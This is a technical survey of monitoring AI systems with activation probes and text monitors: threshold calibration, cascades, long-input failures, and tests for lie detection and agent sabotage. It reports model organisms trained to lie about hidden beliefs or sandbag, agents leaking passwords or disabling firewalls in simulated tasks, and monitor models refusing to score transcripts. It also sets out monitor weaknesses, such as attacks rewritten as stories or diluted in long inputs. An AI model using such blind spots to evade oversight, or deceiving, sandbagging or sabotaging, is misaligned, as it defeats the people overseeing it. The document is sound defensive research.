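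Gao also counted false alarms in an unusual way, running each case ten times and counting a false alarm if any of the harmless attempts crossed the threshold. This suits a system that retries its tasks but not one that runs each task once. The AUROC of 0.922 compares individual attempts, so part of the gap between it and the zero detections comes from counting by case instead of by attempt. When Gao scored a single attempt per case, the text-based monitor's recall at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. The audit does establish that none of these problems was visible in the AUROC.

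A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe specifically to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced recall from 72% to 57%, so the method is not yet reliable.

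### Weighing misses against false alarms

Instead of fixing a budget for false alarms, a builder can put a price on each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of Google's probes this way, with these weights on the error rates:

- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on hard negatives
- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic

The team weighted ordinary traffic heavily because attacks are rare, and hard negatives lightly because it thinks it is acceptable to flag a harmless cybersecurity question now and then.

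Suppose a lower threshold would cut the miss rate by 8 percentage points and raise the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 0.5 points. With a weight of 5 on misses and 50 on false alarms, the gain is 5 × 8 = 40 and the loss is 50 × 0.5 = 25, so the lower threshold is better. If misses had a weight of 1, the gain would be 8 and the higher threshold would be better.

Because the weights apply to rates, the number of false alarms that equals one missed attack depends on how common attacks are. In the service with ten million exchanges and 100 harmful ones, a rise of one point in the false-positive rate means 100,000 more false alarms. Under Google's weights, that is as bad as a rise of ten points in the miss rate, or ten more missed attacks. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. With a miss weight of 1, the figure would be 2,000. Converting the weights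 into counts makes it easier for the people who will deal with the alarms to decide whether they agree with them.

The table shows the rolling probe's errors with the final miss weight of 5 and with the team's earlier weight of 1, which let too many attacks through.

| Error of the rolling probe | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
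| False alarms, short hard negatives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The weighting also determined which of the 100 training runs to keep, so the results in the two columns may come from different probes as well as different thresholds.

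The choice of weights changes which classifier ranks best. With a miss weight of 5, a text monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error. With a weight of 1 it came eighth, although its decisions were identical, because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. The same change moved a version of the rolling probe with 20 attention heads from seventh to first, and the plain attention probe from ninth to third, although the plain probe still missed nearly all long attacks. A published ranking of monitors is therefore of little use to someone who would weight the errors differently, unless the paper also gives the separate error rates, as this one does.

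Some of those error rates come from very few test cases. Every false-alarm rate for multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set almost certainly contained 61 conversations. The 11.48% in the table is therefore seven false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 22%. Some probes raised no false alarms on this set with a miss weight of 1, but by the formula for certifying thresholds, that shows only that their true rate is probably below 4.8%. The rates for short hard negatives are multiples of 1/149, which suggests a set of 149 cases. The team had more than 33,000 test cases for ordinary short prompts.

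The paper also lists no hard negatives in the validation data used to set the threshold. Their weight of 2 therefore affected how the team ranked the finished classifiers, but not each probe's threshold. A builder who cares about false alarms for security professionals should include hard negatives of this kind when setting the threshold.

### Topic words and other shortcuts

Many false alarms come from probes that learned a shortcut, such as a word that was common in the harmful training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes to separate public collections of harmful prompts from everyday instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so the task did not require understanding harm.

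They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 17% or less, so the probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing. They also reacted to vocabulary, with a false-positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

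Shortcuts also cause misses. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on two others, the probes on Llama-3.1-70B caught at most 17% of the prompts.

The researchers' data supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the weakness is inherent in probing. The harmless training examples were everyday requests and trivia questions, so training didn't penalize a probe for reacting to the form of a question or to the word "kill". When asked directly, the models classified at least 96% of the harmful and harmless prompts correctly, so they could make a distinction that the probes' training didn't require.

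Hard negatives are harmless training examples that share words and phrasing with harmful ones, so a probe has to use something else to separate the two. For their work on chemical weapons, He and colleagues generated examples in matched pairs. They combined a rule about forbidden information with an invented persona and a situation, such as an appeal to authority, then had a language model write one request that broke the rule and one legitimate question on a related topic. Google's team made multi-turn hard negatives by joining harmless single questions about cybersecurity into conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become one.

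Hard negatives reduce the problem but don't remove it. He and colleagues point out that Anthropic's earlier probe had trained on plenty of harmless scientific text and still raised false alarms on it, so they also changed the aggregation. To test for shortcuts, they put 64 terms linked to biological weapons in 12 innocent settings each, such as a crossword clue, a typo correction or a translation, and kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe and a fine-tuned text classifier had a lower AUROC on this set than on the other biology tests.

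Anthropic's earlier probe design flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too derivative as the name of a fictional disease, but the new design did not. Most of the probes, including the new one, still flagged players who wanted tips for *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Questions about infecting more countries share vocabulary with a real plot and seem to have the same purpose, and only the context of the game makes them harmless.

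The measured false-positive rate depends heavily on the harmless cases in the test. He et al. tested a chemical-weapons probe on Llama-3.1-8B against several harmless sets, using a version of AUROC that covers only low false-positive rates. The probe scored 99.9% against science exam questions, 87.6% against random chatbot conversations, and 68.0% against real users' questions about chemistry. A builder who calibrates the threshold on exam questions will get far more false alarms than expected when users ask about chemistry.

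### A calibration procedure

1. Decide what an alarm will do and which unit it affects, then turn the number of false alarms the operator can handle into a rate. A team that can review 500 false alarms a day on ten million exchanges needs a false-positive rate of 0.005%. Certifying that takes about 60,000 harmless exchanges. If the team can't collect that many, it should choose a gentler response to an alarm and a looser budget.
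2. Freeze the probe, its layers and its aggregation rule. Any later change to them requires a new calibration.
3. Draw harmless units at random from recent traffic that played no part in training or layer selection. Take only one from each user or project, so that the units are independent.
4. Run the monitor over each unit exactly as it will run in deployment, and record the highest score it reaches at any point. Read the top-scoring units by hand. With one harmful exchange in 100,000, a random sample of 60,000 has a 45% chance of containing at least one, and a single harmful exchange left in the sample can push the threshold far too high.
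5. Set the threshold by the method of Tong and colleagues. With the minimum number of cases, this is the highest harmless score. With more cases, it is a lower one.
6. Measure recall at that threshold on harmful cases that the probe has never seen, and give the counts along with the percentage. The last-token probe in Gao's AgentDojo test caught 20 of 38 cases at the 10% setting, which is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 36% to 69%. If recall is too low, improve the probe or revise the budget openly.
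7. Measure false alarms separately on hard negatives and on each important group of users or tasks. At the 5% setting, Gao's text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.
8. Let the monitor run on live traffic for a while without acting on its alarms. Because harmful exchanges are so rare, the share of all exchanges that set off the alarm is almost the same as the false-positive rate. In the example at the start, the two are 0.0508% and 0.05%, so the operator can check the budget without labeling anything. If the share is well above the budget, either the traffic differs from the calibration sample or someone has begun an attack, and reading a few dozen of the alarms will usually show which.

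## Pairing the probe with a text monitor

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a second check. Developers therefore often use a probe as the first stage of a *cascade*, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes some cases to one that needs more, usually a text monitor. A cascade uses a small fraction of the compute needed to run the text monitor on all traffic, and in some tests it also makes fewer errors than the text monitor alone.

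### How a cascade works

A cascade uses two thresholds to sort exchanges by their probe score. With a lower threshold of 0.2 and an upper one of 0.95, for example, it does the following:

- **Clear:** if the score is 0.2 or less, the exchange goes ahead and the text monitor never reads it.
- **Escalate:** if the score is between 0.2 and 0.95, the text monitor reads the exchange.
- **Flag:** if the score is 0.95 or more, the alarm goes off at once.

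The average cost per exchange is

cost = *c*_probe + *s* × *c*_text

where *c*_probe is the cost of the probe, *s* the share of exchanges that the system escalates, and *c*_text the cost of one check by the text monitor. Suppose that the text monitor costs 10,000 times as much as the probe and the system escalates 5% of exchanges. If the probe costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 1 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 501 units per exchange, about a twentieth of the cost of using the text monitor on everything.

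A small language model saves much less compute than a probe when used as the first stage. If it uses a third as much compute as the second stage, the cascade cannot cut compute by more than a factor of three, however few exchanges it escalates. A probe uses almost no compute per token, so the cascade's total compute depends almost entirely on *s*.

The lower threshold limits how much the cascade can catch. If 10% of harmful exchanges score below it, the cascade misses at least 10%, however good the text monitor is. The upper threshold has to be strict, because exchanges above it set off an alarm without the text monitor checking them.

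The service from the previous section handles ten million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose the probe escalates 5% of the harmless exchanges and 95 of the harmful ones, with no upper threshold. If the text monitor flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it reads and 90% of the harmful ones, the cascade catches about 86 harmful exchanges a day and raises about 5,000 false alarms. A probe on its own would need a false-positive rate of 0.05% to raise so few false alarms.

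The builder has to measure that 1% on escalated exchanges, because the harmless exchanges that get escalated are the ones that look most harmful. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, it raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but on 14% of short hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones).

Escalation also takes time. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, a language-model judge took 0.5 to 0.85 seconds per check, depending on how many earlier steps it read. A cascade adds this delay only to the cases it escalates.

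### Which cases to escalate

Three published cascades choose their cases differently.

| | High-stakes study | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Conversations with a lot at stake | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model that supplies the activations | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Text monitor | Several, with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
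| Cases escalated | Those closest to the median probe score | Those between two thresholds | Those above one threshold |
| Final result for these cases | Average of the two scores | The text monitor's verdict | Weighted average of the two scores |

In the high-stakes study, McKenzie and colleagues rank conversations by probe score and send those closest to the median to the text monitor. This works on their test sets because half of the conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic, where almost all conversations are harmless, the median is the score of a typical harmless conversation, so the same rule would escalate ordinary conversations and leave out the suspicious ones. A builder should therefore escalate uncertain cases, as the study suggests, but define them by fixed score thresholds.

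Google's team first tried a band of equal width on both sides of the probe's decision threshold, then set the upper and lower thresholds separately. This helps when one kind of error is worse than the other. If false alarms are the main concern, the builder can raise the upper threshold so that the text monitor checks nearly every potential alarm, without escalating more low-scoring exchanges.

Anthropic sets no upper threshold on the probe score, so a high score alone never blocks a reply. This suits a probe that is prone to false alarms. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku classifier against recorded attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

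### How to combine the two scores

In Google's cascade, the text monitor's yes or no replaces the probe's score. Anthropic instead combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_text

For example, suppose the alarm threshold is zero and an exchange has a probe score of 3 and a text score of −1. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the alarm goes off. The text monitor alone would have cleared the exchange, but the high probe score outweighs the slightly negative text score. With a probe score of 1 and a text score of −2, the combined score is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, and the exchange goes ahead.

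The exact weights seem to matter little. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

Averaging requires a text monitor that produces a score. McKenzie and colleagues got a score from ordinary language models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to two continuations, one stating that the conversation was high-stakes and one stating that it was low-stakes. This also avoided refusals, because the models often refused to answer questions about the test conversations.

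### What a cascade saves

Anthropic built two cascades, one without a probe and one with, and the cost formula reproduces the difference in their costs. In the older cascade, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage, and about 10% of traffic was escalated. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that, as the paper reports. The newer cascade has a nearly free probe as its first stage and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so it costs about 0.055 units, or about an eighth as much, which also matches the paper.

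The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The full cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic, so refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

The new cascade needs 3.5% of the compute of Anthropic's older pair of text classifiers. Part of this reduction came from an updated classifier that needs less compute, rather than from cascading. Without a probe, the cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than a single exchange classifier, and the updated classifier accounted for a factor of three.

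How low the refusal rate looks also depends on the comparison. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system in 2025. The paper's own version of that earlier system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. These figures come from different periods, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic, but they provide no evidence that adding the probe reduced refusals.

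Google reports that a cascade of its probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper also describes a cascade that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if those prompts were of average length. The two figures may describe different thresholds, or the escalated prompts may have been much shorter than average. Length makes a large difference because a text monitor has to read every token, and some of the test prompts have nearly a million. A builder should therefore calculate *c*_text from the escalated cases, not from average traffic.

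A more expensive text monitor is not always better. In Google's tests, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The savings in the high-stakes study were smaller, usually a factor of two or three at equal performance. For example, a cascade that sent 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well as running that model on every case. The balanced test sets probably explain much of the gap. When half the cases are positive, many lie near the decision boundary, whereas most production traffic is easy to clear.

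Anthropic has since used the same design for other kinds of misuse. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, also covers probes for prompt injection (planted instructions). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as writing that attacks almost never succeed when these probes are combined with the model's own training and the Auto Mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That result reflects all the defenses together, so it does not show how much the probes contribute.

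### When the pair catches more than the text monitor alone

The evidence that a cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer errors. The clearest accuracy gain was on Anthropic's roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, where averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. It also beat averaging two text classifiers, which costs more to run.

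McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a probe improved results for small and medium-sized text monitors, including a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe alone. But no cascade beat their strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Google's cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, but the confidence intervals overlap for most settings. The team also chose the best setting by trying many thresholds on the test data, which slightly favors the cascade. So a probe can make a modest text monitor more accurate, but with a strong one, a builder can count only on saving compute.

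#### Why different errors help

Two monitors work well together if they make different mistakes. Suppose the scores of two monitors follow bell curves, and on each monitor harmful exchanges score three standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each monitor catches 46% of harmful exchanges. Averaging the two scores leaves the gap between harmful and harmless exchanges unchanged but reduces the random variation. If each score has variance σ² and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has variance

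σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

| Correlation between errors | Recall of the average at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0 | 88% |

A second monitor that makes nearly the same errors as the first is therefore almost useless, even if it is just as accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked the recorded attacks. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than a smaller text classifier's ranking did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The low correlation is useful here because the probe is also accurate on its own. Otherwise it would prove little, since random scores would have a correlation of zero.

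Google's error rates show a similar pattern for the rolling probe and Flash, each running alone.

| Error | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% |
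| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash flags conversations about cybersecurity more readily than the probe does, so it catches more multi-turn attacks but also raises more false alarms on harmless conversations. This cannot fully explain the difference between the two monitors, because the probe caught more of the known jailbreaks.

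A cascade gets only part of this benefit. If an attack written as a story gets a low probe score, the cascade clears it and Flash never reads it. Random checks of cleared exchanges will rarely find such misses. In the example with ten million exchanges a day, the probe clears about 9.5 million, of which five are harmful, so a daily sample of 10,000 cleared exchanges would include a harmful one about once every 190 days. To find out what the lower threshold lets through, the builder has to run known attacks through the probe, including kinds it was not trained on.

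### What activations add to the text

In Anthropic's announcement of its new classifiers, the company writes that the probe appears to see things the external classifier can't. This cannot mean that the activations contain additional information about a request, because the model computes them from the text with fixed weights. In information theory, this follows from the *data-processing inequality*. If *Y* is the correct label, *X* the text and *H* the activations computed from it, then

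*I*(*Y*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Two exchanges with identical text have identical activations in the same model, so no probe can tell them apart.

But the inequality describes an ideal monitor, and a real text monitor can miss information that is in the text. A probe can use what the watched model computed while processing that text. In Anthropic's tests, the probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were built from smaller models. The probe's errors may therefore differ from the classifiers' because Claude Sonnet 4 is a more capable model, rather than because of anything special about activations.

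The argument also assumes that the text monitor has the model's weights. The monitor does not need them to judge whether a request is dangerous, but it may need them to judge what a particular model believes or would have done in other circumstances, because two models can write the same answer for different reasons.

#### Comparing the original run with copies

Oldfield and colleagues' comparison of original runs with altered copies is relevant to this second kind of question. In their main task, four open models read forum posts and, after a hint from the user, judged whether the post's author was in the wrong. The monitor was a small set of extra weights inside the model. These weights were active only after the model had answered, when it was asked whether the hint had changed its answer.

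The researchers first checked that such a monitor could read information found only in activations. They added a random vector, with either a plus or a minus sign, to the model's activations at one layer and trained the monitor to report the sign. It succeeded, although the text contained no clue. A small gain in the main test would therefore not mean that the monitor couldn't read activations.

The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models.

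| Source of the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer to the question, without training | 0.64–0.80 |
| How strongly the model preferred its chosen answer | 0.92–0.96 |
| Monitor trained on a paraphrase of the post | 0.87–0.91 |
| Monitor trained on the same words in a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Monitor trained on the same conversation with a new system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Monitor trained on the original run | 0.96–0.98 |

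The original run beat the best copy by at most 0.014, but it beat the paraphrase by 0.07 to 0.10. The exact words therefore mattered much more than the original computation, so an operator who plans to replay saved conversations should keep them word for word.

In 13% to 17% of the test cases, paraphrasing the post changed the label, because the model's answer without the hint depended on how the post was worded. Every method did worse on these cases than on the others, and the simple measure of how strongly the model preferred its answer lost up to 0.275 AUROC. The monitor trained on the original run did best on all four models, often by a wider margin than in the full test.

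Oldfield and colleagues compared activation monitors with each other, not with text monitors. They cite two other 2026 studies in which predictors that used activations did not consistently beat predictors that used only text. For detecting misuse, then, the main reasons to add a probe are that it takes little compute and makes different errors from the text monitor. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a probe can reveal lies that leave no trace in the text.

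Replaying an exchange word for word works about as well for monitoring as reading the activations live, so the second stage of a cascade could be another activation monitor instead of a text monitor. An operator could replay only the escalated exchanges and use a monitor that needs more compute, such as one that appends a follow-up question. With 5% of traffic escalated, the extra compute would be manageable.

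### Text monitors on long inputs

A cascade sends its hardest cases to the text monitor, and many text monitors do much worse on long inputs. *LongGuard* tested 15 safety classifiers, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on short harmful passages surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text. On average, they caught 76% of the passages in 256-word inputs but only 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words. When the researchers filled the long inputs with copies of the harmful passage instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. So most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text, which also affects probes that average over many tokens.

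The classifiers' performance on harmless inputs fell by just 1.3 percentage points on average, so an operator who tracks only false alarms would not notice the problem.

Models differ widely in how much worse they perform on long text. In *LongGuard*, WildGuard-7B went from catching 86% of harmful passages to almost none, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell from 84% to 69%. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones, and Pro missed 16% and 13%.

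A cascade with a weak text monitor can perform worse than the probe alone. Google's rolling probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, but a cascade that sent every attack the probe caught to Flash-Lite and used its result could miss more than half of them. An upper threshold on the probe score prevents some of these mistakes because the clearest cases skip the text monitor. A weighted average of the two scores can also help, since a high probe score still counts when the text monitor doesn't flag anything.

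Long agent tasks cause similar problems. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, which hid the differences between monitors.

In *StepShield*, the language-model judge scored 0.71 for catching misbehavior early on tasks of 3 to 8 steps, but only 0.47 on tasks of 15 to 20 steps. It did slightly better when it read only the five preceding steps (0.59) than when it read all of them (0.55). Reading fewer steps also takes less compute, but the judge can miss an attack whose parts are far apart.

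#### Splitting the input or pointing to a passage

The simplest remedy is to split a long input into chunks, check each one and raise an alarm if any looks harmful. *LongGuard* tested this on six classifiers, using chunks of 64 to 512 words depending on the length of the input. Across five benchmarks, splitting raised the average score by about 22 points. It helped most with the classifiers whose scores had fallen the most, and it made almost no difference to PolyGuard-7B, which was already fairly robust.

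Splitting the input into chunks brings back the problem of repeated checks. An input of 32,768 words has 64 chunks of 512 words. If the text monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% per chunk and the errors are independent, it flags 47% of harmless inputs of that length. The builder therefore has to set the threshold on whole documents. Checking chunks separately also misses a request whose parts look harmless on their own.

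A probe that scores every token shows where the suspicious text is, so a cascade could give the text monitor the highest-scoring passages, some surrounding text, and the user's latest request instead of the full input. *LongGuard* found that classifiers' average recall rose from 48% to 70% when they saw only the harmful passage, but fell to 24% when they saw an equal amount of random text from around it. Neither Google nor Anthropic reports selecting passages this way, so a builder would have to compare it with sending the full input, especially on attacks that spread the evidence across a long conversation.

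## Testing a monitor meant to catch lying or sabotage by the model

A test for lying needs labels based on what the model believes, which the transcript may not show. Wrong labels can make a probe look better or worse than it is, so the builder has to settle the labels before measuring the probe's performance.

### When a false statement is a lie

A model that says the sky is green is lying only if it believes otherwise. Training may have made it believe that the sky is green, in which case it is mistaken, or only taught it to produce the sentence, in which case it may have no belief on the matter. A lie detector should not flag the statement in either case, but a test that labels every false statement a lie would count this as a missed detection.

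Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They leave out misleading statements that are true, and they don't try to establish intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

1. The context contains clear evidence. For example, a tool result shows that a payment failed, and the model tells the user that it went through.
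2. The model gives one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure. In their answer-key test, the researchers kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs.
3. The model could not have done well on its training data without learning the fact. This covers common knowledge as well as beliefs that researchers plant on purpose.

With evidence of the first kind, the label is the same for any competent model, so researchers can label a transcript once and reuse it across models. In the other cases, the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another, and a text monitor given only the sentence can't distinguish the two.

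Cooney and colleagues point out that all such tests are circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect in some setting, so the tests leave out the best-hidden lies.

To support a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", a detector has to track what the model believes. But a monitor that passes suspicious steps to a reviewer can be useful even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as misbehavior in general.

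### Model organisms that may not be lying

Most tests of trained lying use model organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these families was built to underperform on tests, and its creators wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

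The best-supported family is the models that secretly assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. Even in this family, the original version trained to assume a female user treated the user as male in 23% of cases in a new test.

Many model organisms are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. The ordinary version, with no hidden goal, answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" When asked about four bad behaviors that nobody had trained into it, it also confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a model can't tell whether it has a hidden goal, its denial may not be a lie, and a probe that doesn't flag it may be right.

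Tests that don't use model organisms can have bad labels too. In one public dataset, models supposedly lie by giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the labels, and it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. The answer key was wrong for some questions, so an answer labeled as a lie could be correct.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

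To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues designed their own model organisms to reason openly about the hidden belief before denying it. They wrote a system prompt describing the behavior, had a Qwen model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had a second model clean up the answers. They then trained the Qwen model on these answers without the prompt. Using seven behaviors and two Qwen models, they made 14 organisms, 13 of which were usable. The other did not lie consistently.

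The tests included only lies where the written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. One organism translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form *allée*, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The organisms that underperform in math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions.

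The study compared four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and its answer
- the linear probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which averages its scores over the answer
- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no to a question about whether it lied
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and uses how strongly the model leans each way

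All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. But the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had much worse median results on the trained model organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
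|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge works only when the model writes out revealing reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, which the researchers had selected for such reasoning, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on prompted lies from four older models, including Llama-3.3-70B, that don't write out their reasoning.

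The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the earlier one's balanced accuracy is close to chance. It still tends to score lies higher than honest answers, so much of the failure comes from its threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions would exceed it, and scores on questions about hidden goals apparently fall in a different range.

To help explain the drops, the researchers ran a control experiment in which they gave the system prompt for the gender secret to a Qwen model without the organisms' training, then tested the detectors on its denials. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its weakness on the organisms probably comes from their training. The earlier probe and the unrelated questions stayed at 0.50 and 0.51, so they can't detect this kind of lie even when a prompt causes it.

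Cooney and colleagues also corrected the best-known result for the earlier probe, a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. They could reproduce it only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses. When they set the threshold from the harmless responses' average scores instead, the same probe's recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

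### Sabotage in simulated workplaces

Hollinsworth and colleagues covered many kinds of falsehood in the FIBS training set to try to make probes general. It has 28 families of examples, and 76% of the transcripts come from older datasets with a follow-up question added. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive. A confession after a lie counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier falsehood.

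Another 18% of the transcripts come from models that lied in deception games, under pressure or while playing a disreputable character. About 0.7% of the labels were wrong, according to a check with Claude Fable 5. Hardly any of the text came from the models the researchers later monitored.

Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four probe designs on each of the three largest agents. Nine of the 12 gains were statistically clear. Most gains were no larger than 0.01, but on Kimi K3 the axial probe gained 0.026 and the MLP ensemble gained 0.175.

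The researchers tested on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, each with 25 honest runs and 25 with sabotage, and on 628 system-administration tasks from BashArena. Each BashArena task had one honest run and four with sabotage, such as leaking passwords or disabling the firewall.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but the gaps in recall at a 1% false-positive rate were large. The table compares the EFC probe with two text monitors, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the agent's own model reading its transcript, on the same BashArena steps.

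| Agent | Text monitor | Monitor's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Monitor's recall | Probe's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Own model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Own model | 0.866 | 0.972 | none | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
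| Kimi K3 | Own model | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The probes did not win everywhere. On SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps and the EFC probe caught 64.5%.

Some of the probes' lead comes from how the text monitors reported their scores, which were whole numbers from 0 to 100. Nemotron's own model gave the maximum score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so no threshold could keep its false-positive rate to 1%, and the table shows no recall for it. Sol had the same problem on BashArena with every agent. A monitor with finer scores might have done much better.

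Safety filters also caused Claude Opus 5.5 to refuse to score about half of the Qwen agent's sabotage steps on SHADE-Arena and about 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion, which again left no usable threshold at a 1% false positive rate.

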